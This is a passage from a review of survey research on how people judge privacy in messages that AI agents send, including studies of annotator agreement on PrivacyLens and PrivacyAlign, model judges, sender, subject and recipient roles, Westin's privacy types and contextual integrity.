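| Which message is better | 78.1% | 44% | 0.606 |
| Whether a message leaks | 78.4% | 51% | 0.558 |
| Whether a message omits something needed | 75.8% | 72% | 0.120 |

The bottom two rows have almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas. Annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, and two people ticking that box at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to this. Their figures also imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked it only about one time in four, compared with about four in five for leaks. The task may explain part of this gap, because annotators saw only the two messages and not the records the agent had read. They could notice a missing detail mainly when the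 other message contained it.

*PrivacyAlign* probably overstates how far people agree about borderline messages. It kept a pair of messages only if three AI models all found a leak in at least one of them and most of the models agreed on which was better, so clear cases are overrepresented. Annotators could also revise their answers after reading an AI-generated comparison of the two messages, which may have brought some answers closer together.

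### How far people agree about an agent's message

In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) studied how far people agreed about replies to 90 scenarios drawn at random from *PrivacyLens*, the benchmark that contains the example of John's job search. OpenAI's GPT-5, instructed to protect privacy, wrote one reply for each scenario. In the United States, 94 people each rated the replies to five scenarios, so every reply had at least five raters.

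In 78% of evaluations, participants thought that the reply mostly or completely respected privacy norms. But alpha among people rating the same reply was only 0.36, close to the value in the small example above. In 88% of scenarios, at least one rater differed from the others on whether the reply respected privacy norms. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, since a single step on a five-point scale counts as a difference. Even if each rater had an 80% chance of choosing the most common answer, all five would choose it in only a third of scenarios. Stronger evidence of disagreement is that raters chose opposite ends of the scale in 30% of scenarios.

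Participants explained their disagreements. One reply contained a temporary password in plain text. Two participants accepted this, while others thought the password should never go by email. In another, GPT-5 asked a childcare support group for advice and gave the children's names. Three raters thought this violated privacy norms, and two thought the names were relevant to the request. Dana's group could easily disagree in the same way about "a friend of mine starts hospital treatment".

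This disagreement arose even though *PrivacyLens* contains only cases that people had already agreed were sensitive. Shao and colleagues built it from 493 one-line descriptions of flows, taken from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups, and paid participants asked to think of violations. They kept a description if at least two of three annotators called it privacy-sensitive. The annotators' agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure for more than two raters. The two studies used different questions and scales, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.36 is only suggestive. Still, people may agree that a manager shouldn't hear about an employee's job search but disagree about whether a particular email reveals too much.

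Five raters are too few to establish whether most people would object to a particular message. If three of five object, the true share of objectors among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Wu and colleagues' study is still good evidence that people often disagree.

### Why a model judge hides the disagreement

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Wu and colleagues gave their survey to five models and ran each model five times. Runs of the same model agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.88 or higher, and agreement across the five models was 0.78. They then compared each model's ratings with the average person's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the scenarios in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, which is weak to moderate.

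Consistent ratings from models don't show that people agree. The judge gives nearly the same verdict when run again, and so does a different model, so the usual reliability checks come out well. A designer who sees only these ratings could easily conclude that the answers are settled. But the variation between runs comes from randomness in how a model generates text, not from differences between people. If a benchmark contained a hundred messages like the one to the childcare group and the judge passed all of them, the agent would get a perfect score even though three in five people objected to every message.

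Pooling ratings from several models doesn't recover the disagreement among human raters. When asked whether replies respected personal privacy preferences, Qwen-3 answered "agree" for every scenario, while the other models' answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "agree". The pooled ratings had the same spread for every scenario, whether or not the human raters had agreed.

The models also missed obvious mistakes. In one scenario, a friend asked for job-hunting tips and the reply described someone else's upcoming interview. Four of the five human raters noticed, but all 25 model runs rated the reply helpful.

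Model judges don't always agree, however. On replies to the *PrivacyAlign* scenarios, four newer judges reached an average kappa of only 0.47 on leaks. When Tamber and colleagues added the human annotators' labels and explanations to the judges' instructions, the average rose to 0.71. The judges also came closer to the researchers' own labels for 30 test items. The added labels and explanations seem to make a judge better informed, and a designer who must use a model judge should include them. But they also push the judges towards a single answer. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single set of privacy norms, and that combining people's judgments into one score can hide legitimate disagreement. To see how people are split, a designer has to keep the individual human ratings and count the objections.

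### Limits of the surveys

Most participants belonged to online panels in the United States. Apthorpe and colleagues' sample was younger and better educated than the US population. Tamber and colleagues' annotators lived in more than 20 countries, but all had to be fluent in English.

The surveys also record what people say, which may differ from what they do. Among the ChatGPT users who mostly considered their conversations sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with it and 35% their finances. Their willingness to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personal answers averaged 16.6 on the scale from 0 to 100. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised it only to 24.7. Many people have since started using agents that read email, so these answers predicted behaviour poorly. But behaviour doesn't reliably show what people accept either. Someone may tell a chatbot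 about an illness because doing so is useful, without accepting that the company may pass the information on.

Asking people what they would accept may also be the wrong way to find a norm. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, argues that studies often confuse preferences with norms. A norm can serve a common good that some individuals would rather do without, and it can also reflect what the paper, quoting Nissenbaum, calls "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". On this view, a survey is a starting point for finding a norm. The objection is fair, but a designer who skips the survey is likely to rely on a guess, which has the same weakness and reflects fewer people's views. Wu and colleagues partly addressed the objection by asking separately about norms and personal preferences, and people disagreed widely on both.

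These studies also did not survey people in Sam's position. Participants judged flows of their own information or, as outsiders, other people's messages. Guo and colleagues' work suggests that people's answers would change with their role.

The studies about agents also used deliberately troublesome scenarios. *PrivacyLens* consists of flows that people had called sensitive, and *PrivacyAlign* kept a scenario only if an AI agent had leaked something in it. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how much people disagree about everything an agent sends. Most of Dana's messages are probably more like a note that the restaurant has closed for repairs, and none of these surveys measured how often people disagree about messages like that.

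## How role, relationship and the use of an agent change what people accept

Dana sends the message about dinner, the group receives it and Sam is its subject. The surveys described so far can't show whether people in these roles would judge the same message differently, or whether they would mind it more if an agent had sent it. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both. In August 2025 the researchers recruited 169 US adults through the online panel Prolific and randomly assigned each person one role, giving 63 senders, 42 subjects and 64 recipients. They told 85 participants that the sender's AI assistant was writing and sending the messages automatically. The other 84 judged messages that people sent themselves.

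### Nine versions of the same news

Guo and colleagues took 60 scenarios from *PrivacyLens*. In 20, people share their own information, and in 40 they share someone else's. In one of the 40, a person tells a mutual friend over Messenger about the new daily routine of Emily, who has survived violence from a partner. For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, one for each combination of three levels of detail and three levels of identifiability. Two of the researchers checked and lightly edited the messages.

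In Emily's case, the general version mentions only a healthier daily routine. The moderately detailed version adds morning jogs, a support meeting and a first therapy session. The very detailed version also includes where she jogs and the name of the organisation she visited. Each version comes in three forms, beginning "A friend of mine", "Our close friend" or "Emily".

Participants saw the nine versions in random order and answered yes or no, separately for each, to whether they would be comfortable with it. Senders judged sharing the information that way, subjects judged having it shared about them, and recipients judged receiving it. Most people judged ten scenarios, which gave 1,650 sets of nine answers.

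The table shows how often people said yes to each version, across all scenarios, all roles and both kinds of sending. The figures come from *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same data.

| Level of detail | Anonymous ("A friend of mine") | Partly identifiable ("Our close friend") | Named ("Emily") |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.76% | 56.91% | 36.73% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.64% | 51.03% | 33.33% |
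| Very detailed | 55.94% | 44.42% | 29.21% |

Naming the person in a general message lowered acceptance by 37 points, while adding full detail to an anonymous message lowered it by 18. People were more comfortable with a detailed account of an unnamed friend than with a general remark about a named one. Once a message named someone, extra detail lowered acceptance by only about 8 more points, perhaps because most people already found the message unacceptable.

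The study design probably exaggerates these differences. Participants were told to judge the messages by detail and identifiers and to ignore style, and the survey highlighted the details and identifiers in the text. Someone who glances at a message in a group chat sees no highlighting and doesn't have eight alternatives to compare it with. The ranking of the versions is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

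In 12.85% of the sets, the participant rejected all nine versions. In 15.03% the participant accepted all nine, and in the remaining 72.12% accepted some and rejected others. One person, asked to imagine being a friend with a recent traumatic experience, accepted the general messages and refused the detailed ones.

The small share of outright rejections is surprising, since *PrivacyLens* contains only flows that break a privacy norm. In one of the chosen scenarios, a therapist posts about a client's addiction on Facebook, and in another an employee tells colleagues in a group chat about a co-worker's possible pregnancy. Even so, participants were usually comfortable with some wording of the message, so an agent that never mentioned such topics would be stricter than most of them. But the survey asked only whether people were comfortable with a message, not whether they wanted someone to send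 it. As with the other studies built on *PrivacyLens*, the percentages don't carry over to ordinary messages.

### Sender, subject and recipient

Guo and colleagues found that role had no significant effect on overall acceptance, and that subjects reacted to names almost exactly as senders did. They had expected subjects to be the strictest, because any harm falls on them.

Recipients did differ in two narrower ways. When the message was about someone else, recipients' acceptance fell less steeply than senders' as the message became more identifying. When senders shared their own information, recipients were less put off by added detail. So the earlier finding that what people accept depends on their role applies mainly to recipients.

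The result was not significant, but with 42 subjects, a real difference could still exist. Based on the paper's standard errors, if senders accept a certain message half the time, subjects might accept it anywhere from about 40% to 60% of the time. The study rules out a large gap between people in Dana's position and people in Sam's only on average, and only for people like these participants. It can't show whether a particular Dana and Sam would agree.

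The similarity between senders and subjects also seems to conflict with Pu and Grossklags's finding that people put a lower price on their friends' data than on their own. But those participants were trading the data for a cheaper or better app, whereas the senders in Guo and colleagues' study lost nothing by answering no. Dana does have something to lose, because her friends may find a bare change of date cold. In a survey she might set the same limits as Sam, but then share more when she wants the group to understand.

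Recipients' leniency can mislead an agent that learns from reactions. The dinner group would probably mind the use of Sam's name less than Sam would, so if the agent includes it and nobody in the group objects, the agent has learned very little about whether Sam would object.

### What changes when an agent sends the message

Having an AI assistant send the message had no significant effect on overall acceptance either, although the drop in acceptance for messages in which people shared their own information was just short of significance. When an assistant rather than a person sent the message, acceptance fell more steeply as the message pointed more clearly to a particular individual, but added detail made no more difference.

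Guo and colleagues then compared acceptance of each version with and without an assistant. The table lists the changes that remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Who judged | Whose information it was | Change when an AI assistant sent the message |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The sender's own | Named versions lost 28 to 30 points |
| Recipients | Someone else's | Named versions lost 13 to 15 points; the two more detailed anonymous versions gained 14 to 16 |
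| Senders | Their own | Named versions lost 24 points, except the most detailed |
| Senders | Someone else's | No significant change |
| Subjects | Their own, passed on by the sender | No significant change |

People who received a message thus cared most about whether an assistant had sent it, although they hadn't chosen to use one. The increase for detailed anonymous messages means using an agent doesn't simply make people want less information. It is less clear why names became a problem. Recipients may suspect nobody thought about whether to include the name, but the survey didn't collect reasons.

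Some of the losses may instead have arisen because some participants objected to an assistant pretending to be the sender. When senders were writing about themselves from their own accounts, the researchers had to identify them in the message. In one example, the named version opened with "Jane here", while the anonymous one described the sender's activities as those of some people the sender knew. An assistant that writes "Jane here" is pretending to be Jane. That can't explain the losses when the message was about someone else, which were about half as large.

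The effect sizes are also statistically uncertain. Different people judged the two kinds of sending, with roughly thirty recipients in each group. The comparison of versions treated each scenario as separate evidence, though the same thirty or so people judged all of them. The main regression allowed for some people saying yes more often than others, but not for some people caring more about names than others. If one group happened to include more people who dislike names, this could look like an effect of the assistant in both analyses. The effect is more credible because it appeared both when people shared their own information and when they shared someone else's, but another sample should confirm it before a designer relies on a figure such as 15 points.

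A study of online dating reached a similar conclusion about recipients. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) measured how receptive people are to AI agents on both sides of a contact and concluded that matching through agents "will succeed or fail receiver-first". It also argues that people who would decline contact from an agent can't do so if they can't tell it is an agent. Guo and colleagues' recipients knew that an assistant was writing. If Dana's agent writes as Dana, though, the group will judge the message as hers, so a lack of complaints won't show that they would accept the same message from an agent.

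### How far people agreed when they shared a role

Guo and colleagues measured agreement between two sets of answers as the share of the nine versions that got the same answer in both. Two people with the same scenario, role and kind of sending agreed on 59% of the versions, on average. One person's answers in two different scenarios agreed on 64%.

Both numbers need kappa's correction for chance agreement. Two people answering at random, at the rates in the acceptance table, would agree 61% of the time on the general anonymous message (0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26) and about 54% of the time across all nine versions. Two people in the same situation therefore agreed only 5 percentage points more often than chance, about a tenth of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

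According to Guo and colleagues, agreement ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 across the 320 combinations of scenario, role and kind of sending, with at least five people in each. The low average doesn't seem to come from careless answers. In about four-fifths of the sets, acceptance never rose as the message became more detailed, and in nearly as many the same was true for identifiability. Most people's answers followed a sensible pattern, but people differed on how much detail and identifiability they would accept.

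The regression gives another view of this. It estimates how much baselines vary between participants and between scenarios, after taking account of the factors the researchers measured:

| Whose information senders shared | Variance between participants | Variance between scenarios | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 2.04 | 0.30 | About 7 to 1 |
| Someone else's | 1.11 | 0.36 | About 3 to 1 |

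If a typical person in a typical scenario would accept a message about someone else half the time, a person one standard deviation more permissive than average would accept it about 74% of the time, and a person one standard deviation stricter would accept it about 26% of the time. A scenario one standard deviation more acceptable than average would raise the typical person's rate only to about 65%, and a scenario one standard deviation less acceptable would lower it to about 35%.

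These ratios would almost certainly be smaller for an agent's whole workload. Every scenario broke a norm, so the study left out the many flows that nearly everyone accepts, such as a friend passing on the new date of a dinner. Including them would have made the scenarios vary more and reduced the share of variation due to people. For both agent design and the dispute over whether expectations follow the situation or the person, the study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that much depends on whom you ask when a flow is already sensitive.

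People differ in how strict they are, but it isn't clear who will be strict. Guo and colleagues found that participants' attitudes to AI had no significant effect, even when an assistant sent the message. Age had no significant effect either, but this is weak evidence about the oldest and youngest adults, since only seven participants were 65 or over and eleven were under 25.

A twelve-question scale of people's need for privacy did a little better. It didn't predict overall acceptance, but including a name lowered acceptance more among people who scored high. In scenarios about someone else, the regression estimates were that high scorers would accept 15.1% of named messages and low scorers 25.4%. Both groups accepted about 72% of anonymous messages. So whether Sam is a private person matters less if Dana's agent leaves out Sam's name, at least for the average message.

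### Friends, managers, doctors and strangers

Guo and colleagues' scenarios include messages to close friends, managers, colleagues and strangers, but the study doesn't compare them. Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management offers an explanation of why they might differ. In this theory, people regard private information as something they own. They set rules for releasing it and weigh the benefits of telling someone, such as support, against the independence that comes with keeping it to themselves.

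Under communication privacy management (CPM) theory, people who confide in someone make that person a co-owner of the information. The CPM Center, which researches the theory, describes co-owners as responsible for controlling the information, although the person who confided in them still expects to keep control. According to the chapter *Communication privacy management theory*, the people who share a secret then have to settle who else may learn it, how much outsiders may know, and who has the right to pass it on. When someone breaks these rules, or the rules were never settled, the result is called boundary turbulence, such as an argument or a decision never to confide in that person again.

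Petronio's account adds to contextual integrity, which compares a flow of information with the norms of its context. Dana's friends may have a norm that they can mention one another's illnesses in general terms. But for Petronio, the understanding Sam and Dana had when Sam told her is a rule between the two of them, and it binds Dana whatever her other friends do. An agent can judge the norm correctly and still break the rule, especially if Sam and Dana agreed on it by phone and the agent has no record of the call.

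Closeness also affects these rules. Guo and colleagues cite 2011 work by Wiese and co-workers, which found that how close people feel to someone can influence what they are willing to share, beyond whether they call that person a friend. They also cite Olson and co-workers, who in 2005 grouped possible recipients by how similarly people treated them when deciding what to share. The groups included spouse, family, co-workers and the public, which in that study meant people such as salesmen. An agent with access to Dana's contacts may be able to identify her brother and the people who work with Sam, but a contact list rarely records how close anyone is.

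Sam's co-worker could also belong to two groups, colleagues and friends. *Understanding Disclosure of Health Information to Workplace Friends* uses Petronio's theory to study what people tell such co-workers about their health. It treats these disclosures as common, but says people decide each time whether to tell, depending on their aims and on how the listener responds. Sam may have told one colleague in March and decided in April not to tell another. When Dana's agent mentions the treatment, it makes that decision for Sam without seeing how the colleague reacts.

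People aren't always more comfortable sharing personal data with those closest to them. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 80 older adults rated how comfortable they were with an AI care assistant using seven kinds of personal data, or sharing them with clinicians or with care partners, the people who help with their everyday care. On a scale from 1 to 7, average comfort was 5.50 for use by the assistant itself, 5.28 for sharing with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with care partners. Clinicians may have rated slightly higher than care partners because they have a professional duty of secrecy and a clear use for the information, while a care partner may worry or interfere. Carmen, the teenager who used a song lyric to hide her sadness from her mother, made a similar choice.

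The differences between recipients were small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 5% for the kind of data. The recipient's effect also depended on the kind of data, so a single ranking of recipients would mislead an agent. The assistant's high score shouldn't reassure a designer, because it measured comfort with the assistant using the data to personalise its help rather than sharing it with another person. Dana may be happy for her agent to read Sam's email but unhappy if the agent repeats it.

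Patients don't tell their doctors everything either. *Addressing communication dynamics in traditional medicine use disclosure to physicians* applies Petronio's theory to patients' decisions about whether to tell their physicians they use traditional medicine. In its account, patients see this information as their own and share it under rules that depend on trust and risk. An agent that booked a medical appointment and attached everything relevant from the user's files would make that decision for the user.

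There is less evidence about power. A manager can act on news of an illness or a job search in ways a friend can't, for instance by passing someone over for a promotion, which gives employees a reason not to tell managers. But a manager is also usually less close than a friend, and none of these studies varies power and closeness separately, so they can't show how much of the reluctance to tell a manager comes from each. Both explanations usually lead an agent to write the same draft, but they would lead to different drafts for a manager who is also an old friend.

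### Applying this to Dana's drafts

Each of Dana's drafts that mentions a friend resembles one of the nine versions:

| Draft | Nearest version | Acceptance across the study |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new date | None, since it gives no information about Sam | Not tested |
| "A friend needs me" | General, anonymous | 73.76% |
| A friend's hospital treatment | Moderately detailed and anonymous, but partly identifiable to the co-worker | 67.64% or 51.03% |
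| The full reason, with Sam's name | Moderately detailed, named | 33.33% |

The figure for the full reason is probably too high here because it includes messages in which people shared their own information. The regression's estimates of 15% to 25% are a better guide for named messages about someone else. The figure for "a friend needs me" may be too low because that message reveals less than even the general messages in the study.

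Based on these results, Dana's agent should remove the name before detail, because including a name lowers acceptance about twice as much. It should judge how easily a draft identifies someone by what Sam's co-worker already knows. It should also be more careful with names than Dana would be at the table, because recipients accepted fewer names from an assistant, even when they were willing to hear more about someone who stayed anonymous.

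The agent can go wrong by imitating Dana's past messages. If it learns that she usually writes "Maya has the flu" or "Tom's interview went well", it will include names as well, but people who accept a name from Dana may not accept it from her agent. A designer can check for this by showing the same drafts to two groups of readers, telling only one group that an agent wrote them, and comparing how many in each group object to the drafts that include names.

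A designer can also test the agent by keeping Dana's request and Sam's email the same and changing only the recipient, from Sam's brother to a stranger to Sam's manager. If the agent writes the same sentence to all three, it is ignoring the relationship. If the sentence changes, the designer still has to check whether the change is justified. The agent might give the brother the full reason because he is family, even though Sam has told only Dana and the hospital.

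## Whether expectations depend on the situation or on the kind of person

In Guo and colleagues' study, people in the same role often set different limits for the same message, so a developer would like to tell strict people from relaxed ones. Suppose Dana's agent asks her a few privacy questions during setup, classes her as relaxed, and from then on explains her plans freely to her friends. Another agent might ask Dana nothing and look only at the situation, in which news of Sam's illness would pass from a friend to a dinner group that includes Sam's colleague. The first agent would probably give the group the full reason, while the second would probably leave Sam out of the message. Researchers have long disagreed about which approach better predicts what people accept.

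### Westin's three types

Alan Westin, an American privacy scholar, ran more than thirty surveys between 1978 and 2004. In 1995 he introduced a short questionnaire called the Privacy Segmentation Index, which Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014), in *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*, describe and test. Respondents say how strongly they agree with three statements, which run roughly as follows:

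1. Consumers no longer have any control over what companies do with their personal information.
2. Most businesses treat customers' information properly and keep it confidential.
3. Today's laws and business practices protect consumers' privacy reasonably well.

Agreeing with statement 1 counts as concern, and so does disagreeing with statement 2 or 3. People who show concern on all three are "fundamentalists", people who show it on none are "unconcerned", and everyone else is a "pragmatist".

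This rule makes a large middle group likely. Each of the three answers either shows concern or doesn't, so there are eight possible combinations, and six of them make someone a pragmatist. If everyone tossed a coin for each answer, 75% would be classified as pragmatists and 12.5% as each of the other two types.

The label "pragmatist" also implies more than the answers show. A 2002 report by Harris Interactive, the polling firm that ran some of Westin's surveys, described pragmatists as people who weigh the pros and cons of sharing information before deciding whether it makes sense. None of the three statements is about weighing pros and cons. Someone who thinks consumers have lost all control but trusts businesses and the law counts as a pragmatist simply for having mixed opinions.

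| Survey | Fundamentalists | Pragmatists | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westin and Harris Interactive, 2001 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Westin and Harris Interactive, 2003 | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Google Consumer Surveys, January 2014 | 38% | 57% | 6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, early 2014 | 49% | 40% | 10% |

Woodruff and colleagues took the 2003 figures from Kumaraguru and Cranor's 2005 review of Westin's studies and collected both sets of 2014 figures themselves. The share of fundamentalists differs by 11 points between the two 2014 samples, which were taken only weeks apart, so how researchers recruit people seems to matter at least as much as the year. Pragmatists were the largest group in three of the four surveys, which is why the type influenced policy.

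### A policy built for pragmatists

The United States has largely relied on "notice and choice", in which companies publish their privacy policies and consumers pick the services that suit them. According to the abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers*, this approach depends on rational consumers who read the policies and choose by their preferences, and Westin's types were long used to predict those preferences. If most people already weigh benefits and drawbacks, regulators need only make sure they have the information and the options.

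Regulators did use the types. Dissent (2011) reports in *Chris Hoofnagle’s comments on preliminary FTC report on protecting consumer privacy* that Hoofnagle, a law professor, objected that staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had adopted Westin's account of consumers in a report on privacy. The types were still used in policy debates years later. ITIF argued in *Privacy Fundamentalists Don’t Care About the Privacy Preferences of the Silent Majority* (2020) that most people are pragmatists who make sensible trades, such as giving a hotel their contact details for free Wi-Fi.

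An agent that asks Dana for access to her inbox and treats her click as sufficient permission also assumes that she has considered what the agent will read and decided that the help is worth it.

### What pragmatists knew

Hoofnagle and Urban (2014), in *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus*, found that pragmatists had substantial gaps in their knowledge of the practices of businesses they dealt with, and concluded that "pragmatic" was the wrong word for someone choosing without knowing the terms. An earlier survey of Californians, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Privacy Research Challenges Self-Regulation*, similarly found that fundamentalists were much more likely than others to be right about privacy rules. The researchers doubted that voluntary rules and opt-outs serve pragmatists well.

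People who already care about privacy may read more about it, so these results don't show that knowledge makes people strict. Either explanation weakens the case for assuming that an untroubled user has made a considered choice. Dana may be untroubled by her agent's memory because she has thought about it, or because she doesn't know that the agent keeps notes on her friends.

### Whether the types predict anything

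Westin's types would still be useful to an agent if they predicted what people do. Woodruff and colleagues tested this with 884 people in the United States. Participants answered Westin's questions and, at least a week later, imagined themselves in three situations drawn at random from twenty. In one, a marketing company offered $1,000 and free genetic testing for the rights to all their medical records. In another, their friends wanted them to join an app that publicly shares its users' locations. Participants rated how likely they were to go along, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

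The three types of people did not differ significantly in their ratings of any of the twenty situations. A person's type explained 2% of the variance in the ratings on average, and at most 7%. Even the 2% is probably mostly noise, because about 128 people rated each situation, and splitting that many people into three groups at random would explain about 1.6% on average (2 ÷ 127). Fundamentalists gave 55% of the answers at one end of the scale and 51% at the other.

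The types didn't predict decisions, so Woodruff and colleagues tested whether they predict how people feel about consequences. They told participants how each situation would turn out and asked again. The medical records might help to find a cure for a deadly disease, or the participant might lose a job because of a misleading genetic result. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no difference between how fundamentalists and the unconcerned reacted to any of the 74 outcomes.

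They also tried to improve the questionnaire's predictions by letting a clustering algorithm find the three groups, but the new groups predicted choices no better than Westin's. The algorithm put almost a third of his fundamentalists into the middle group, so the cut-off between types is fairly arbitrary.

In another experiment, Woodruff and colleagues gave 6,000 people either Westin's statements or versions that named a company instead of referring to businesses in general.

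| Whom the statements were about | Fundamentalists | Pragmatists | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in general | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Walmart | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 57% | 25% |

Five times as many people counted as unconcerned when the statements were about Amazon. A person's type therefore depends partly on which company they have in mind, although the measure is supposed to describe the person.

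In the main study, only about one participant in ten was unconcerned, so each situation had about thirteen of them, too few to detect a moderate difference. The situations were imaginary, and nearly all were about giving one's own data to an organisation. But Woodruff and colleagues cite earlier work by Consolvo and co-workers, in which the types also poorly predicted how people responded when friends, family and others they knew asked for their location. That is closer to an agent's situation than selling medical records.

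### What general attitudes still predict

Woodruff and colleagues note that failing to find a connection doesn't prove there is none, and that the types may still capture something deep about how people see privacy. But they suspect there is a limit to how well any set of types can work, because grouping people by general attitude leaves out the details on which particular decisions depend.

The Niskanen Center's *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States* defends the types for a different purpose. It considers them useful in public debate as a reminder that people have many values and don't always want more privacy if it means giving up something else. That is a reasonable use of a population survey. A legislator might want to know roughly how many people distrust companies without needing to predict what any one of them would tell a dinner group.

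Questionnaires on narrower attitudes are somewhat better predictors, as Guo and colleagues' need-for-privacy scale was for objections to names. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, who asked about passing on facts that an AI system had inferred or predicted about someone. People who felt more resigned to losing control of their data rated this as less appropriate overall. The result surprised the researchers, since one might expect resigned people to accept more. It also suggests that an agent could be wrong to treat resignation as permission, because a user who says "they have all my data anyway" may object more than most to having such inferences shared.

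### Norms that belong to contexts

In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people move between areas of life with different purposes, such as health care, work, school and friendship, and each area has its own norms about information that help it serve its purpose. Patients tell doctors things that they keep from their employers, and they would get worse care if they withheld them from doctors too. On Nissenbaum's account, such a patient is consistently following the norms of each context, whereas on Westin's scheme the same patient looks unconcerned in the clinic and fundamentalist in the office.

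To test a new practice, she first uses the five parameters to describe the information flow before and after the change, and finds the norm that already governs it. A departure from that norm counts against the practice at first, but a defender can justify the practice by showing that it does better on wider values, such as fairness and freedom from harm, and serves the purposes of the context.

The test can be applied to an agent that reads a friend's email. Without the agent, Sam wrote to Dana, who remembered the news and used her own discretion. Now a company's software also reads the email and may bring it up while Dana is writing to someone else. This changes both who receives the news and the condition under which Sam shared it, so the test starts with a presumption against the practice. Dana might argue that the agent helps her keep the 12th free, as Sam asked, and so serves their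 friendship. That argument justifies searching the inbox for clashes with the dinner, but not telling the group about the chemotherapy, which helps neither Sam nor the friendship.

A critic can apply the same test to a custom that everyone is used to. In an office where managers routinely tell the whole team why someone is on sick leave, for example, a survey might well find the custom normal. Nissenbaum's approach still allows the critic to ask whether the custom helps the office do its work and whom it harms. Staff may hide an illness until it gets worse, and managers learn things that could count against staff at the next promotion. If the custom fails on those points, being long established does not justify it.

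Purposes can also conflict. At the symposium that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report on, Sophia Wushanley gave the example of a physician deciding whether to warn people whom an infected patient may have exposed. Secrecy helps patients speak openly, but a warning protects others. The physician can use Nissenbaum's test to identify what to compare, but still has to judge which matters more.

Norms are also hard to identify when a practice is new. Participants at the symposium discussed school software, where norms are still forming, and found it unclear whether contextual integrity was describing those norms or prescribing them. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty had interviewed 19 students in grades 9 to 12, most of whom accepted the ordinary collection of academic data by software their schools chose. But the students often couldn't refuse to use the software, so their acceptance may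 have been mere compliance. Noah Apthorpe warned of "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes people's expectations until a doubtful flow seems normal. Agents are just as new, and if people get used to messages that explain too much because agents keep sending them, researchers who later survey those people could mistake the habit for a norm.

### Adding the context to Westin's question

Westin's statements don't specify the information, the recipient or the purpose, so respondents must imagine them. Martin and Nissenbaum argue in *Measuring Privacy* (2015, published 2016) that this makes the answers misleading. Two respondents with identical expectations might fall into different types because one was thinking of a bank and the other of an advertiser.

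Their experiments specified details that Westin had left open, including the context, the organisation involved and what it did with the information, and asked whether each case met people's expectations of privacy. These details mattered much more than Westin's types. Even people of the unconcerned type judged, on average, that the cases fell short of their expectations, and changing the details shifted judgments within each type. How sensitive people found information also depended heavily on the context and on its use, although earlier surveys had treated sensitivity as a fixed property of a kind of data.

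Martin and Nissenbaum conclude in the published abstract that if differences between consumers hide a shared view of which uses are inappropriate, governments can rule out those uses for everyone instead of leaving each person to choose.

The experiments support the criticism of Westin better than they support the shared view. The people labeled "unconcerned" were dissatisfied on average, so the label is misleading. But averages can't show how far two individuals agreed about one case, as the earlier examples with split ratings made clear. The cases were also about what happens to consumers' information. People may largely agree that a company shouldn't use their data in some hidden way and still disagree about whether a friend may mention an illness.

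### Individual and momentary reasons

A norm can't account for every reason a person might have. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* gives the example of a restaurant that wants a phone number for a booking. Most people find this acceptable, but a user who has usually refused such requests might refuse this one too. In the paper's experiments, language models predicted a user's new decisions significantly better when they had that user's earlier decisions than when they had only general norms.

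Reasons also change from week to week. Sam might not usually mind colleagues knowing about the chemotherapy, but might mind very much in the week before a performance review. Sam might decide on Thursday to tell the co-worker and lose the nerve on Friday. A survey of what people may say about their friends' illnesses could not reveal any of this.

A defender of contextual integrity can reply that norms often let a particular person decide. For example, patients decide who hears of their illness. An agent that follows this norm doesn't need to predict Sam's reasons, because under the norm Dana shouldn't pass on the news without Sam's agreement.

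The reply works well for Sam's illness but less well for things people usually discuss freely, such as a friend's new flat or holiday plans. An agent following the norm could share these and would not notice that a particular friend had a reason to keep them private, such as a stalker or an estranged parent. People with unusual reasons for secrecy are often hurt most by a disclosure, and a norm based on most people's circumstances is least reliable for them.

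### Weighing people against situations

Guo and colleagues found that baselines varied three to seven times as much across participants as across scenarios, which seems to favour the view that expectations depend on the person. Martin and Nissenbaum's results seem to favour the situation, but the two sets of findings are compatible.

People can differ a great deal without falling into recognisable types. Guo and colleagues measured how much individuals differed, whatever the cause. Martin and Nissenbaum measured how much of the difference a questionnaire could capture, as did Woodruff and colleagues. The evidence suggests that people do differ, but that Westin's questionnaire captures almost none of the difference.

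The other reason is the choice of scenarios. Every scenario in Guo and colleagues' study broke a privacy norm. An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. Three people rate messages, and the strict rater always scores a message one point lower than the middle rater does, while the relaxed rater scores it one point higher. Both rows of the table have the same raters but different messages.

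| Messages in the survey | Middle person's ratings | Variance between people | Variance between messages | Share due to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar messages about an illness | −0.5, 0, +0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 80% |
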